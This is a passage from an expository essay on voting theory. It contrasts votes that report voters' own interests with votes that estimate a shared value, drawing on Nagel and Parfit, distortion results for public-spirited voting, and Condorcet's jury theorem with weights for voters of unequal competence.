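# Agent-centred and agent-neutral value in voting: when votes report interests and when they estimate a shared value

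## Two kinds of value and two readings of a vote

Writers on democracy and on social choice (the study of how groups combine individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective ones) have understood votes in two ways. On the first, a vote reports what would be good for the voter, and the count balances these reports against each other. On the second, a vote is the voter's fallible judgment of which option is best by a standard that all the voters share, and the count pools the judgments, much as a surveyor averages several measurements of one field. A friend who votes for the Thai restaurant because she likes Thai food is reporting her own interest, while a doctor who votes for surgery on a patient is estimating what is best for the patient. A citizen who votes on a tax may be doing either, and the ballot doesn't show which.

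Moral philosophers distinguish agent-relative value (some writers prefer "agent-centred") from agent-neutral value. The description of an agent-relative value refers back to the person who has reason to pursue it, as "my welfare" and "my child's welfare" do. An agent-neutral value gives everyone the same aim, such as people's welfare, whoever they are.

### Nagel's test and Parfit's

The philosopher Thomas Nagel starts from the idea that if something is a reason for one person to act, it has a general form that applies to anyone in comparable circumstances. He grants that this might be false, or true only of some reasons, but thinks it the natural place to start. In "The Limits of Objectivity", a lecture in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Nagel calls a reason agent-relative if its general form includes an essential reference to the person to whom it applies, and agent-neutral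 if it does not. That an act would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world is an agent-neutral reason to do it. That an act would be in one's own interest is an agent-relative reason. If Jones and Smith both accept that people have reason to pursue their own interests, and some event would help Jones and harm Smith, then Jones has reason to want it to happen and Smith has, in Nagel's words, "the same reason to want it not to happen".

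Michael Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, applies the test to a phone call. Someone has a reason to phone a friend, because the call would make the friend happy. Two different principles could lie behind that reason:

- For every person p and every act A: if A would bring happiness to somebody, p has a reason to see that A is done.
- For every person p and every act A: if A would bring happiness to a friend of p, p has a reason to see that A is done.

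The principle about p's friend is agent-relative because its "if" clause mentions p, while the principle about making someone happy is agent-neutral because its "if" clause does not. An observer who sees only the call cannot tell which principle the caller follows. The two principles would give different reasons if a call to a stranger produced just as much happiness, because the neutral principle would then give the caller just as much reason to phone the stranger.

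Egoism and utilitarianism are the standard examples, and Buckland writes both in this form in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*. For the egoist, if an act tends to benefit p, then p has reason to promote it. For the utilitarian, if an act tends to maximise the total of everyone's utility, then p has reason to promote it. Although egoism is agent-relative, agent-relative reasons need not be selfish. A person's reasons to help their own friends and keep their own promises are agent-relative, even when doing so is against their interests. Nagel counts both agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons as objective, since an outsider can understand a person's reason without sharing it.

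The terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" come from Derek Parfit (Nagel had earlier used "objective" and "subjective"), who distinguishes moral theories by the aims they give people. Consequentialist theories give everyone the same ultimate moral aim, that outcomes be as good as possible, so Parfit (1984) calls them agent-neutral. Theories that give different people different aims are agent-relative. Parfit's example is coercion. A consequentialist who thinks coercion bad will want there to be less of it, whoever does the coercing. On a more familiar view, each person should aim not to coerce anyone, and it would be wrong to coerce someone even to reduce coercion overall. People who hold this view accept the same rule but have different aims, because mine is that I don't coerce anyone and yours is that you don't.

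Ridge argues that the two tests always sort reasons in the same way, so long as every reason is a reason to promote some state of affairs. If such a reason does not refer to a particular person, then anyone in a position to promote the outcome has it, and that is what it means to share an aim. Parfit added the proviso that differences in what people are able to do don't count. Two people can share an aim even if only one can act on it, just as two people can want the same candidate to win even if only one has a vote.

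Buckland reviews a dispute that bears on voting. One beer remains at a party, and anyone there has reason to drink it, because drinking it benefits whoever drinks it. This reason seems agent-neutral because it refers to no particular guest, yet it gives each guest the aim of drinking the beer personally, and these aims conflict. John Broome took this to show that a definition in terms of reasons to perform an act, such as John Skorupski's, counts egoism as neutral. Skorupski replied that the phrase about whoever drinks it is ambiguous, and that no reading of it is both neutral and egoistic. Buckland also traces the problem to the ambiguity. Whoever is right about the definition, the same confusion can arise in voting. "Everyone should vote for the option that benefits the person voting" gives voters competing aims, though it sounds like a common purpose. Parfit's question of whether Jones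 would be equally content if Smith got the benefit reveals the conflict.

### Other versions, and a doubt about relative value

Philosophers have drawn the distinction in at least three ways, and Ridge finds a fault in each. Nagel and Parfit both start from general principles, which excludes philosophers who deny that morality rests on such principles. On Philip Pettit's version, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it fully without a pronoun that refers back to the person whose reason it is, as in "the action is in *his* interest". This avoids the appeal to principles but has a problem if reasons are simply facts. The fact that a beer would make me happy is arguably the same as the fact that it would make a particular named person happy, which can be stated without the pronoun. A third version defines agent-neutral reasons as the ones that people can recognise from a detached point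 of view. This makes it controversial whether even egoistic reasons are agent-relative, although they are supposed to be the clearest case. Ridge keeps Nagel's approach but loosens the principles to allow for exceptions. These repairs don't seem to matter for voting, since Nagel's, Parfit's and Pettit's versions all classify the cases that arise there, such as my rent, my child's school and the welfare of the whole town, in the same way.

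Moving from reasons to value raises a deeper worry. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, most of the literature treats agent-relative values as constructions out of agent-relative reasons or principles. Some philosophers go further and speak of states of affairs as "good relative to" a person. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, doubts that anybody grasped this relation before theorists introduced it. Schroeder compares the theory that everyone ought to bring about the most of what is good relative to them with a rival that substitutes "orange-relative-to". If "good-relative-to" only names whatever ranking makes a theory give the right verdicts, the two theories are the same, and the word "good" makes the first seem more appealing than it should.

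Schroeder does not object to "good for" in this way. People understand what it means for a tax policy to be good for some politician's friends without being good. But "good for" is a different relation from "good relative to". A promise can require a person to do something that is worse for that person, so the promiser's benefit can't be what makes keeping it "good relative to" the promiser.

Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, tries to answer the doubt. Two parents have children competing for the same job, and one parent's daughter gets it. It makes sense for her father to celebrate and for the other parent to be disappointed, and neither is mistaken. Cullity compares them to card players on opposite sides of a table, one of whom says the draw pile is on the left and the other that it is on the right. Cullity explains "good" in such remarks as meaning that something is fitting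 to favour, and what is fitting can depend on who is responding. The daughter's success is worth celebrating *by her father* in a way that it is not by a stranger. Cullity concedes that English has no ordinary phrase for this, but notes that words such as "desirable" and "praiseworthy" express the idea of a fitting response.

A theory of voting needs less than Cullity offers. A ballot can be read as a report as long as options can be better or worse *for* voters, which Schroeder accepts. Hurka (2021), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, would contest even this, arguing that philosophy has no useful concept of "good for" unless it is merely descriptive or reduces to plain goodness. But a merely descriptive notion would be enough for most ballots, since voters can report on rent, travel time and how much they enjoy Thai food, whatever the metaphysics of well-being turns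 out to be.

### The same ballots, read twice

A little notation makes the contrast exact. Let u_i(x) be what option x is worth to voter i. Let W(x) be the sum over everyone:

W(x) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + … + u_n(x)

A voter who reports backs the option with the highest u_i(x). A voter who estimates is trying to back the option with the highest W(x), but does not know W(x) and has only an estimate of it:

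voter i's estimate of W(x) = W(x) + e_i(x)

where e_i(x) is that voter's error. The subscript plays the part that the letter p played in the phone call. What an option is worth to a voter has the voter's index on it, and the total has none. Fallibility, on the other hand, does not separate the two readings. A diner can be wrong about whether she will like the fish, so a report may contain an error as well. She has then missed a truth about herself, whereas two voters who misjudge W(x) have missed the same truth.

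Suppose three households share a private road and can afford to resurface it or mend its drain, but not both. Two households would each get 6 units of benefit from the new surface and 5 from the drain. The third has a cellar that floods, and would get nothing from the surface and 9 from the drain. The totals are 12 for the surface and 19 for the drain.

If the households report their own interests, the surface wins by two votes to one. Every ballot is accurate, but the group ends up with the worse option because the ballots don't show that two households gain a little and one loses a great deal. If the households estimate the total value instead, a household votes for the surface only if it has overrated the surface, relative to the drain, by more than 7 units. An outsider who knew only that the households were good judges of the total would have to take a two-to-one vote for the surface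 as evidence that the surface was better. In this case, that evidence would be misleading.

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) draws the same contrast without discussing ethics. On one view, voters' preferences are idiosyncratic, it makes no sense to ask where they came from, and the purpose of voting is to find a compromise that maximises the voters' combined welfare. On the other, some candidates are better than others regardless of anyone's preferences, the ballots are "noisy estimates of this absolute quality", and the purpose of voting is to infer that quality from the ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm pursue the second view, which they think especially sensible for tasks such as choosing documents.

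Both views share an agent-neutral goal, because the person who designs the voting rule wants the greatest combined welfare even when the voters are purely self-interested. The views differ in who adds up that welfare. Under the reporting view, each ballot gives one voter's own interest, and the counting rule adds these together. Under the estimating view, each voter has already tried to judge the combined welfare, and the counting rule averages out their mistakes. If some members report their own interests while others estimate the total, the count mixes two different quantities, so mixed electorates need separate treatment.

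W(x) is made up of what the options are worth to the voters, so it differs from Conitzer and Sandholm's "absolute quality", which exists before anyone's preferences. People can still be right or wrong about W(x). In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann name the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption behind theorems about the reliability of majorities. In the road example, there is a correct alternative once everyone accepts the total as the standard, and no further moral truth has to exist. But some people may not accept that standard.

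### Whose good, and would informed voters agree?

Whose good a voter aims at is a separate question from whether all the voters would want the same option if they knew all the facts. The economist McMurray (2025), in *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?*, sets out the two usual explanations of disagreement. Voters may disagree because policy x favours one group and policy y another, in which case no amount of persuasion should move either side. Or they may share an objective, such as a free, safe and prosperous society, and differ in what they know about how to achieve it. This division is useful for many purposes, but it pairs self-interest with conflict and common purpose with agreement. It leaves out self-interested voters who would want the same option if they knew all the facts, and voters with a common purpose who would still disagree.

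Suppose the passengers on a leaking boat care only about their own survival, and can either bail and wait for help or row for the shore. Their aims are agent-relative, since Jones wants Jones to live and Smith wants Smith to live. But if the leak is too fast for bailing, rowing is better for every one of them, and they would all vote to row if they knew how fast the leak was. Their votes are therefore estimates of the same fact, whether the leak is too fast for bailing, and a majority among them is informative for the same reason as a majority among selfless doctors. Economists call this kind of payoff a common value, meaning that everyone would rank the options alike if everyone knew the facts.

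The passengers agree because they are all in the same boat. If they had to vote on who gets into a dinghy with room for only half of them, the same motives would produce conflict. Each would vote for a list that included his or her own name, and better information would only make the conflict worse.

The remaining combination is a utilitarian and an egalitarian, neither of whom is thinking of personal advantage. Parfit describes both positions as versions of consequentialism. For a utilitarian, the best outcome has the greatest net sum of benefits. Someone who adds a principle of equality may prefer a smaller sum that is shared more evenly. Suppose one budget gives a town's two districts 10 and 2 units of welfare, and another gives them 5 each. Although they agree on these figures, the utilitarian votes for the first budget, which has the larger total (12 against 10), and the egalitarian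 may well vote for the second, which is more equal. Both aims are agent-neutral by Nagel's test, since neither refers back to the person who holds it.

This is consistent with Parfit's talk of common aims. Each theory gives a common aim to everyone *who follows that theory*, and these two people follow different theories. Agent-neutrality is a feature of a theory's content, and people who hold agent-neutral theories can still disagree about which of them is true.

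| Voters' aims | If all knew the facts | Example | What a ballot amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-relative | They would agree | Self-interested passengers on one leaking boat | An estimate of a shared fact |
| Agent-relative | They would disagree | The same passengers, with a dinghy for half of them | A report of the voter's own interest |
| Agent-neutral | They would agree | Doctors who all want the patient to recover | An estimate of a shared fact |
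| Agent-neutral | They would disagree | A utilitarian and an egalitarian choosing a budget | An estimate by the voter's own moral standard |

Whether the bottom row belongs in the table depends on what "the facts" include. If there are moral truths, and a fully informed voter would know them, then either the utilitarian or the egalitarian has made a mistake and would change their mind. Nagel leans towards this view, holding in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values that judgments of value can be "just as true and compelling as objective factual judgments". If there are no such truths, or if nobody can settle them, then pooling the two votes is like averaging one person's guess at the length of a field with another's guess at its width. Ordinary voters presumably disagree in this way fairly often. The central dispute about national elections is whether politics has correct answers of this sort.

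The gap between motive and agreement also affects how to read evidence about turnout. McMurray looked at whether Americans vote less when the people around them are better informed. I can safely leave the decision to voters who know more than I do if they want what I want, but if they are simply pursuing interests opposed to mine, their knowledge does not help me and should not affect whether I vote. McMurray used survey data from nineteen presidential elections between 1948 and 2020, in which interviewers rated how well informed each respondent seemed. A person one step higher on the five-point scale was about 15 percentage points more likely to vote. But with a person's own rating held fixed, moving all of their peers from low to high information was associated with a fall of 25 to 34 percentage points in their chance of voting. Using education or age instead of the ratings gave a similar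 pattern, but using income did not.

McMurray concludes that voters see politics as a joint search for good policies and not merely as a contest over who gets what. The pattern is still a correlation, even after allowing for differences between states and between years, and people may have other reasons to stay at home when their neighbours seem to know more, such as feeling out of their depth. If McMurray's interpretation is right, the pattern is evidence that voters expect to agree with better-informed people, but not that they are altruists, since a selfish passenger on the leaking boat would also be glad to let a ship's carpenter decide.

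### What depends on the reading

Being outvoted shows the difference most plainly. Suppose three people are estimating which of two options is better. Each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and at the outset each option was equally likely to be the better one. One of them finds the other two on the opposite side. Her vote and one of theirs cancel out, which leaves one vote against her, so the chance that she is wrong is 70%. She ought to change her mind, or at least ask the others what they have seen. A diner whose friends prefer another restaurant has no such reason to change her mind, and neither does the household with the flooding cellar. They lost the vote but were right about what they reported, and like Cullity's two parents, they differ from the others without disagreeing.

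Strength of feeling also plays a different role in the two readings. Christian List's *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives both a utilitarian argument for majority rule and an argument from accuracy. The utilitarian argument is that majority rule leaves the fewest people on the losing side and so produces the greatest total utility, provided that everyone has the same amount at stake. List also describes a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that covers votes where the stakes vary. In those votes, total utility is greatest when each voter's weight is proportional to the difference the decision makes to that voter. On the private road the weights would be 1, 1 and 9, and the drain would win by 9 to 2, which is the right answer. However, voters who know about the weights have a strong incentive to exaggerate their stakes.

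If the three households were all estimating the total, weights of this kind would make no sense. The owner of the cellar would be no more likely than the others to be right about the total, and might be less likely, since a wet cellar tends to bias a person's view of the public good. Intensity could still count indirectly, as a sign that somebody had looked into the matter, but the weight would then be given for looking into it.

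If votes are estimates, the case for giving better judges more votes is strong, at least on paper. List notes that majority rule is the most reliable voting rule when voters are equally competent, their errors are independent, and the two possible truths are equally likely beforehand. If some voters are known to be more accurate, counting everyone equally ignores useful information. There are serious practical objections, starting with who decides which voters are more accurate. If votes report interests, the idea itself fails, because expertise may help people see where their own interests lie but doesn't make those interests more important. For example, a food critic who goes out to dinner with friends knows more about restaurants than they do, but her interest in having a good meal is no more important than theirs.

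## Friends choosing a restaurant: votes as reports of private tastes

Ann, Bill and Cath are going out to dinner and have to choose between pizza and Thai food. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ann values pizza at 8 and Thai food at 2, Bill values them at 2 and 5, and Cath at 3 and 5. Compared with Thai food, pizza is therefore worth 6 more to Ann, 3 less to Bill and 2 less to Cath, a net gain of 1. None of them has made a mistake, and they would still disagree if they knew everything about both kitchens.

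Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* uses friends choosing a restaurant as the model of a decision with no right answer. A procedure that treats everyone fairly is what matters morally in such a case. It would make no sense to assign each friend a competence, meaning a probability of picking the correct restaurant, because no restaurant is correct.

### What fairness asks, and what a ranking leaves out

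Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four modest demands of fairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, the rule must accept any combination of votes, treat all voters alike, and treat both options alike. It must also respond to votes, so that if there is a tie and one person changes sides, that person's new side wins.

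Under majority rule, the friends choose the Thai restaurant by two votes to one, although pizza has the larger total, 13 against 12. As with the households on the private road, the votes don't show how strongly anyone feels.

In Mulligan's larger example, a city has $10 million to spend on culture, and its residents are split between renovating the libraries and founding a ballet company. A majority vote may choose the libraries even if ballet would give its fans more pleasure than the libraries would give readers. An alderman then suggests that, since nobody's taste is wrong, the residents should pick whichever project would make the city happier. Mulligan argues that once people accept this aim, the question has a correct answer. The friends could adopt the same aim, but each of them knows their own palate far better than the others'. The sensible way to find the restaurant that would make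 the group happiest overall would still be for each friend to report their own taste and for somebody to add up the reports.

With three or more restaurants, majority preferences can also go round in a circle. Suppose Ann ranks pizza above Indian above Thai, Bill ranks Indian above Thai above pizza, and Cath ranks Thai above pizza above Indian. Then two of the three prefer pizza to Indian, two prefer Indian to Thai, and two prefer Thai to pizza. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions: it accepts any set of individual rankings, always produces a complete and consistent group ranking, puts x above y whenever everyone does, ranks x and y only by how people rank those two, and lets no one person dictate the result. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings carry too little information for good social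 choices. Arrow himself thought that comparing one person's utility with another's "has no meaning", a view that rules out the most obvious extra information. As Mulligan notes, the theorem does not apply to choices between two options.

### Adding up hidden utilities

A utilitarian can still use rankings by treating them as evidence of people's utilities. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012), by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, assumes that each person has a utility for every option. The voting rule uses only rankings, because most people find it much easier to put options in order than to give them numbers. The best rule then picks the option with the largest total utility, as far as anyone can tell from the rankings.

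That rule depends on which utilities are likely. Suppose each person's utility for each option is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With three options, a person's favourite will on average be worth 3/4, the next 1/2 and the last 1/4. These values are equally spaced, so the points should be too, such as 2, 1 and 0. This is the Borda count, which Boutilier and colleagues prove optimal under that assumption.

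The Borda count breaks Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of x and y should depend only on how each person ranks x against y. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen people rank four options, and z beats x by 52 points to 51. One person who ranked x just above z then moves the other two options between x and z, and x now beats z by 52 to 51. The reversal looks arbitrary if the only question is who prefers what. To a utilitarian it is reasonable, since someone who puts two restaurants between x and z probably cares more about the difference.

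All of this assumes that utilities exist, that they can be compared between people, and that the largest sum is the right goal. Boutilier and colleagues accept that each of these assumptions fails in some settings. The assumptions are fairly natural for a group of friends, since people often say "you decide, I don't mind" and their friends know what they mean.

The standard measure of what rankings lose is *distortion*, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006. For a single vote, divide the total welfare of the best option by the total welfare of the winner. For the dinner this is 13/12, or about 1.08. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest value that this ratio can take over all the utilities that voters might have. (Utilities have to be zero or more for the ratio to make sense.)

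Without further assumptions, a voting rule that does not use chance can do arbitrarily badly. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives an example with 100 voters, split evenly between a and b. The supporters of a have utility 1 for a and 0 for b, while the supporters of b have utility 0 for a and 100 for b. Because the ballots are tied, we can assume the rule chooses a, although b would have been 100 times better. If the supporters of b had utility of a million for b instead, the loss would grow to match, so every such rule has unbounded distortion.

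Researchers have usually avoided this by restricting the utilities. One restriction is that each voter's utilities must sum to 1, so that nobody can have vastly more at stake than anybody else. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reports that the lowest possible distortion for a voting rule that doesn't use chance is then of the order of m², where m is the number of options, and that simple plurality voting (most first places wins) achieves it. Another restriction is to treat voters and options as points in a space, with a voter's loss from an option equal to the distance between them. The lowest possible distortion for such a rule is then 3. Flanigan and colleagues object that real elections may not obey either restriction, since a minority may well be much more affected than the majority that outvotes it.

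### When a considerate friend spoils the count

Suppose now that the friends score the restaurants instead of ranking them, and add up the scores. If they all report their own tastes honestly, the sum is what a utilitarian wants to maximise, and pizza wins. But Ann is considerate, so when asked what she wants, she also thinks about how Bill and Cath would feel and reports the total for the whole group.

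Let u_i be what pizza rather than Thai food is worth to person i, and let a_i be the weight that person i gives to each of the others. Person i reports

r_i = u_i + a_i × (the sum of u_j over everyone else)

Person j's welfare enters the count once through j's own report, and again, with weight a_i, through the report of every other person i. Writing A for the sum of all the a's, the total is

r_1 + … + r_n = (1 + A − a_1) u_1 + … + (1 + A − a_n) u_n

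So person j gets the weight 1 + A − a_j. If everyone is equally altruistic, the weights are equal and the ranking of the options does not change. Otherwise, the most altruistic person gets the least weight.

Ann has a_1 = 1 and the other two have 0, so A = 1. In the total, Ann's enjoyment has weight 1, and Bill's and Cath's each have weight 2. The reports are +1, −3 and −2, which add up to −4, so the group goes to the Thai restaurant. If all three had been as considerate as Ann, each would have reported +1 and pizza would have won. The error can occur even if Ann cares less about the others than about herself. If she gives them a weight of a, her report is 6 − 5a and the total is 1 − 5a, so pizza loses if a is above 0.2.

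This is closely related to an objection that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised against utilitarianism in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). BLTC Research's dictionary entry *Preference* explains that Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what I do or get, from *external preferences*, about what other people do or get. He held that people's right to equal consideration requires counting only personal preferences, because counting external ones too leads to "double counting". Ann's wish for pizza is personal, but her wish that Bill and Cath have a nice evening is external, and they have already included their own evenings in the count.

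The formula supports Dworkin only in part. Counting people's welfare several times does no harm if everyone's is counted equally often, as it is when everyone is equally altruistic. But whoever adds up the scores cannot see the a's. Asking everyone to leave the others out of their scores is a simple way to set all the a's to zero.

External preferences can also favour some people over others. Let a_ij be the weight that person i gives to person j's enjoyment. Person j's weight in the total is then 1 plus the sum of a_ij over every other person i, so popular people count for more than 1 and unpopular people for less. If Ann and Bill both dislike Cath, and each subtracts half her enjoyment from their own score, Cath's weight is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, and her enjoyment has no effect on the result.

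*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses a much uglier version, from Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, and a utilitarian calculation may favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real bigots do not have desires strong enough to outweigh the suffering. Chang answers that even weak desires would outweigh it if there were enough bigots or few enough victims. Chang's remedy is to exclude racist and malicious preferences from social welfare. I think this is a separate complaint from double counting, because it concerns what the preferences are for. It would apply even if the bigots' wishes were counted only once, whereas the double-counting objection applies to Ann's kindness as much as to anybody's malice.

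A person's u_i can already depend on how the others feel. If Ann would enjoy her pizza less with two glum friends across the table, then pizza is worth less than +6 to her, and a lower score is an honest report of her own evening. She double counts their interests only if she lowers her score further *for their sake*. In practice, people probably can't separate the two reasons for lowering a score very well.

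### When public spirit improves the result

The work on ranked ballots seems to point the other way. Flanigan and colleagues asked what happens to distortion when voters care about everyone. They give each voter a level of public spirit γ_i between 0 and 1, and the voter ranks the options by

v_i(x) = (1 − γ_i) u_i(x) + γ_i W(x)/n

where W(x) is the total welfare from option x and n is the number of voters. A voter with γ_i = 0 reports a private taste, and a voter with γ_i = 1 ranks the options by average welfare. Apart from a change of scale, this is Ann's kind of altruism.

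In the example with 100 voters, a little public spirit is enough. Average welfare is 0.5 for a and 50 for b, so a supporter of a switches to b once γ is above about 0.02. More generally, suppose a voter with public spirit γ ranks x above y. If y is much better for the group, x must be giving this voter enough personal benefit to make up for it. That benefit is itself part of W(x), so when many voters rank x above y, W(x) can't be tiny. Flanigan and colleagues turn this into a bound, where γ is now the *lowest* public spirit of any voter:

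W(y)/W(x) ≤ ((1 − γ)/γ) × (n / number of voters who rank x above y) + 1

In a vote between two options, the winner has at least half the votes, so the best option can be at most 2(1 − γ)/γ + 1 times as good for the group as the winner, where γ is the weight each voter gives to the group's average benefit and 1 − γ is the weight they give to their own. If everyone weights the two equally, the best option can be at most 3 times as good.

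With more options the guarantee depends on the voting rule. The Copeland rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. Its winner either beats (or ties with) the best option directly, or beats some other option that beats the best one. In the indirect case the bound applies twice, which gives the main theorem: the distortion of Copeland is at most

(2(1 − γ)/γ + 1)²

however many options there are. For plurality the ceiling is m(1 − γ)/γ + 1, which grows with the number of options m.

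| Lowest public spirit of any voter | Copeland, any number of options | Plurality, 5 options | Plurality, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 361 | 46 | 901 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 101 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 26 |

A distortion limit of 361 is a weak guarantee, though it is better than no limit at all. With only a handful of restaurants, plurality's limit is smaller than Copeland's unless people are very public-spirited. Copeland has the advantage when the list is long. Some rules still do very badly, such as the veto rule, which elects the option ranked last by the fewest people and has unbounded distortion unless public spirit is complete.

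The theorem requires every voter to have some public spirit, but Copeland's distortion stays bounded as long as fewer than half the voters are entirely selfish (γ_i = 0). The upper bound does rise, from 9 to 25 if a quarter of voters are entirely selfish and the rest have γ = 0.5. If voters misjudge their own utilities or the group's welfare by a limited factor, the guarantee worsens gradually.

Later papers show the limits of the idea. In *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (2025), Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues prove that with many options, no rule that avoids chance can beat Copeland by more than a constant factor. They also show that when voters divide a budget between projects, the distortion of ranked ballots grows in proportion to the number of projects, even if voters care only about the common good. This happens because a ranking of single projects doesn't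 show whether one expensive project is worth several cheap ones. To fix this, they let voters rank whole bundles of projects. In *Metric Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2024), Bagheridelouee, Nilipour and colleagues return to the model in which costs are distances. They find that public spirit lowers the distortion of most of the rules they consider, but not of veto or of k-approval, where each voter approves a fixed number of options.

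### Why the two findings are compatible

Ann's consideration for her friends did harm because honest scores already count each friend's strength of feeling exactly once. The total was right before she adjusted anything, so an adjustment could only preserve the result or spoil it. Rankings leave out strength of feeling, but when voters who rank the options consider each other's welfare, some of that information returns through the ballots of people who would otherwise have outvoted the person who cares most.

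A show of hands also limits the damage, because Ann has only one vote, whereas she could lower a score by any amount. In a majority vote between two options, extra public spirit can only move a voter towards the option with the larger total, so it never makes the result worse. If Ann alone is public-spirited, she still votes for pizza and the result is the same. But public spirit may not help much here, because it prevents large losses but does little about small ones, and the two restaurants are nearly tied. Cath would switch to pizza only if she gave average welfare more than 6/7 of the weight.

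With three options, public spirit can do harm even on ranked ballots. Flanigan and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule always produces an outcome at least as good when voters become more public-spirited. A reasonable rule here is one that is not a dictatorship and never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. Their guarantee covers the worst case, so a particular vote can still turn out worse.

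Suppose nine friends vote by plurality on pizza, Thai and Indian food:

| | Pizza | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four friends, each | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three friends, each | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Two friends, each | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Total welfare | 40 | 34 | 12 |

If the friends vote selfishly, pizza wins with four votes against three for Thai and two for Indian food, and it is the best option for the group. If everyone instead has γ = 0.5, the two who like Indian food see that it is bad for the group and switch to Thai, their close second choice, which wins by five votes to four. Thai gives the group more total welfare than Indian food but less than pizza, so the switch leaves the group worse off.

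A lot also depends on what considerate voters know. Flanigan and colleagues suggest cultivating public spirit through deliberation, in which people discuss a decision and hear how it would affect others. Friends can do this by talking about dinner before they vote, since "I got ill the last time I had Thai food" is more useful to the group than a vote alone. Without that kind of information, considerate voting can fail. In *Sociotropic Behavior in Voting*, Maly, Nardi and Terzopoulou describe polite friends who each vote for the film they think the others want and end up watching one that nobody wants.

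Their worked example has four voters and four options. Two people rank a first, then c, d and b, and the other two rank b first, then c, d and a. The Borda count picks c, everyone's second choice. Suppose each voter instead ignores their own taste and ranks the options by how many of the *others* put them first. The supporters of a then put b on top, and the supporters of b put a on top. The count produces a tie between a and b, each of which is the last choice of half the group. The voters knew each other's rankings perfectly, but they looked only at first places, so their votes didn't reflect c's broad appeal. Maly and colleagues find that this kind of politeness tends to worsen the results of rules designed to find a compromise. Under a cruder rule such as plurality, it can make the outcome more equitable in some conditions.

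## Doctors choosing a treatment: votes as estimates of one fact

In an example of Mulligan's, three doctors have to choose between two treatment plans, exactly one of which will save their patient's life. Two of the doctors are residents who each have a 70% chance of picking the right plan, and the third is an experienced specialist with an 85% chance. Unlike the friends choosing a restaurant, the doctors all want the same thing, so a vote for the wrong plan can only be a mistake.

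In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Young (1995) traces this view of voting to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who thought the best voting rule was the one most likely to find the best option.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It makes two assumptions about the voters:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
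- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

Given these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With five voters, this rises to 0.683. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate 0.926 for 51 voters and 0.979 for 101. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the probability is only 0.737 even with 1,001 voters.

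Dietrich and Spiekermann compare voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct results settles near p, so if p is above one half, the majority is almost certainly correct. The theorem also depends on people voting for the option they believe is correct. Game theorists have shown for criminal juries that even people with a common goal don't always have reason to do this.

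If competence is below one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.352, and 101 of them with probability 0.021. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, calls jury theorems "two-edged" for this reason. Good doctors can fall below one half on some kinds of case, such as a rare disease that looks like a common one.

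The theorem gives the accuracy of a majority before anybody votes. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calculates how likely each option is to be correct once the votes are known. Suppose 100 voters, each right 60% of the time, split 55 to 45 in favour of option *a*. If *a* is correct, 55 voters were right and 45 were wrong, and if *b* is correct, 45 were right and 55 were wrong. The split is therefore (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if *a* is correct as if *b* is. If the two options were equally likely to be correct before the vote, *a* is about 98% likely to be correct after it. Only the ten-vote margin matters, so a 10–0 vote among ten such people would be equally strong evidence.

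### Weights for unequal judges

The same division shows how to weight voters whose competence differs. Let p_i be the probability that voter i is right, whichever option is correct. Then

P(these votes if a is correct) / P(these votes if b is correct) = (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over the voters for a) / (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over the voters for b)

When a and b were equally likely beforehand, the group should choose a if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The group should therefore give each voter the weight

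w_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

and choose the option with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) calls this the Optimal Weighting Theorem and points out that, if votes are independent, a voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence. The specialist's weight stays the same whoever else is in the room.

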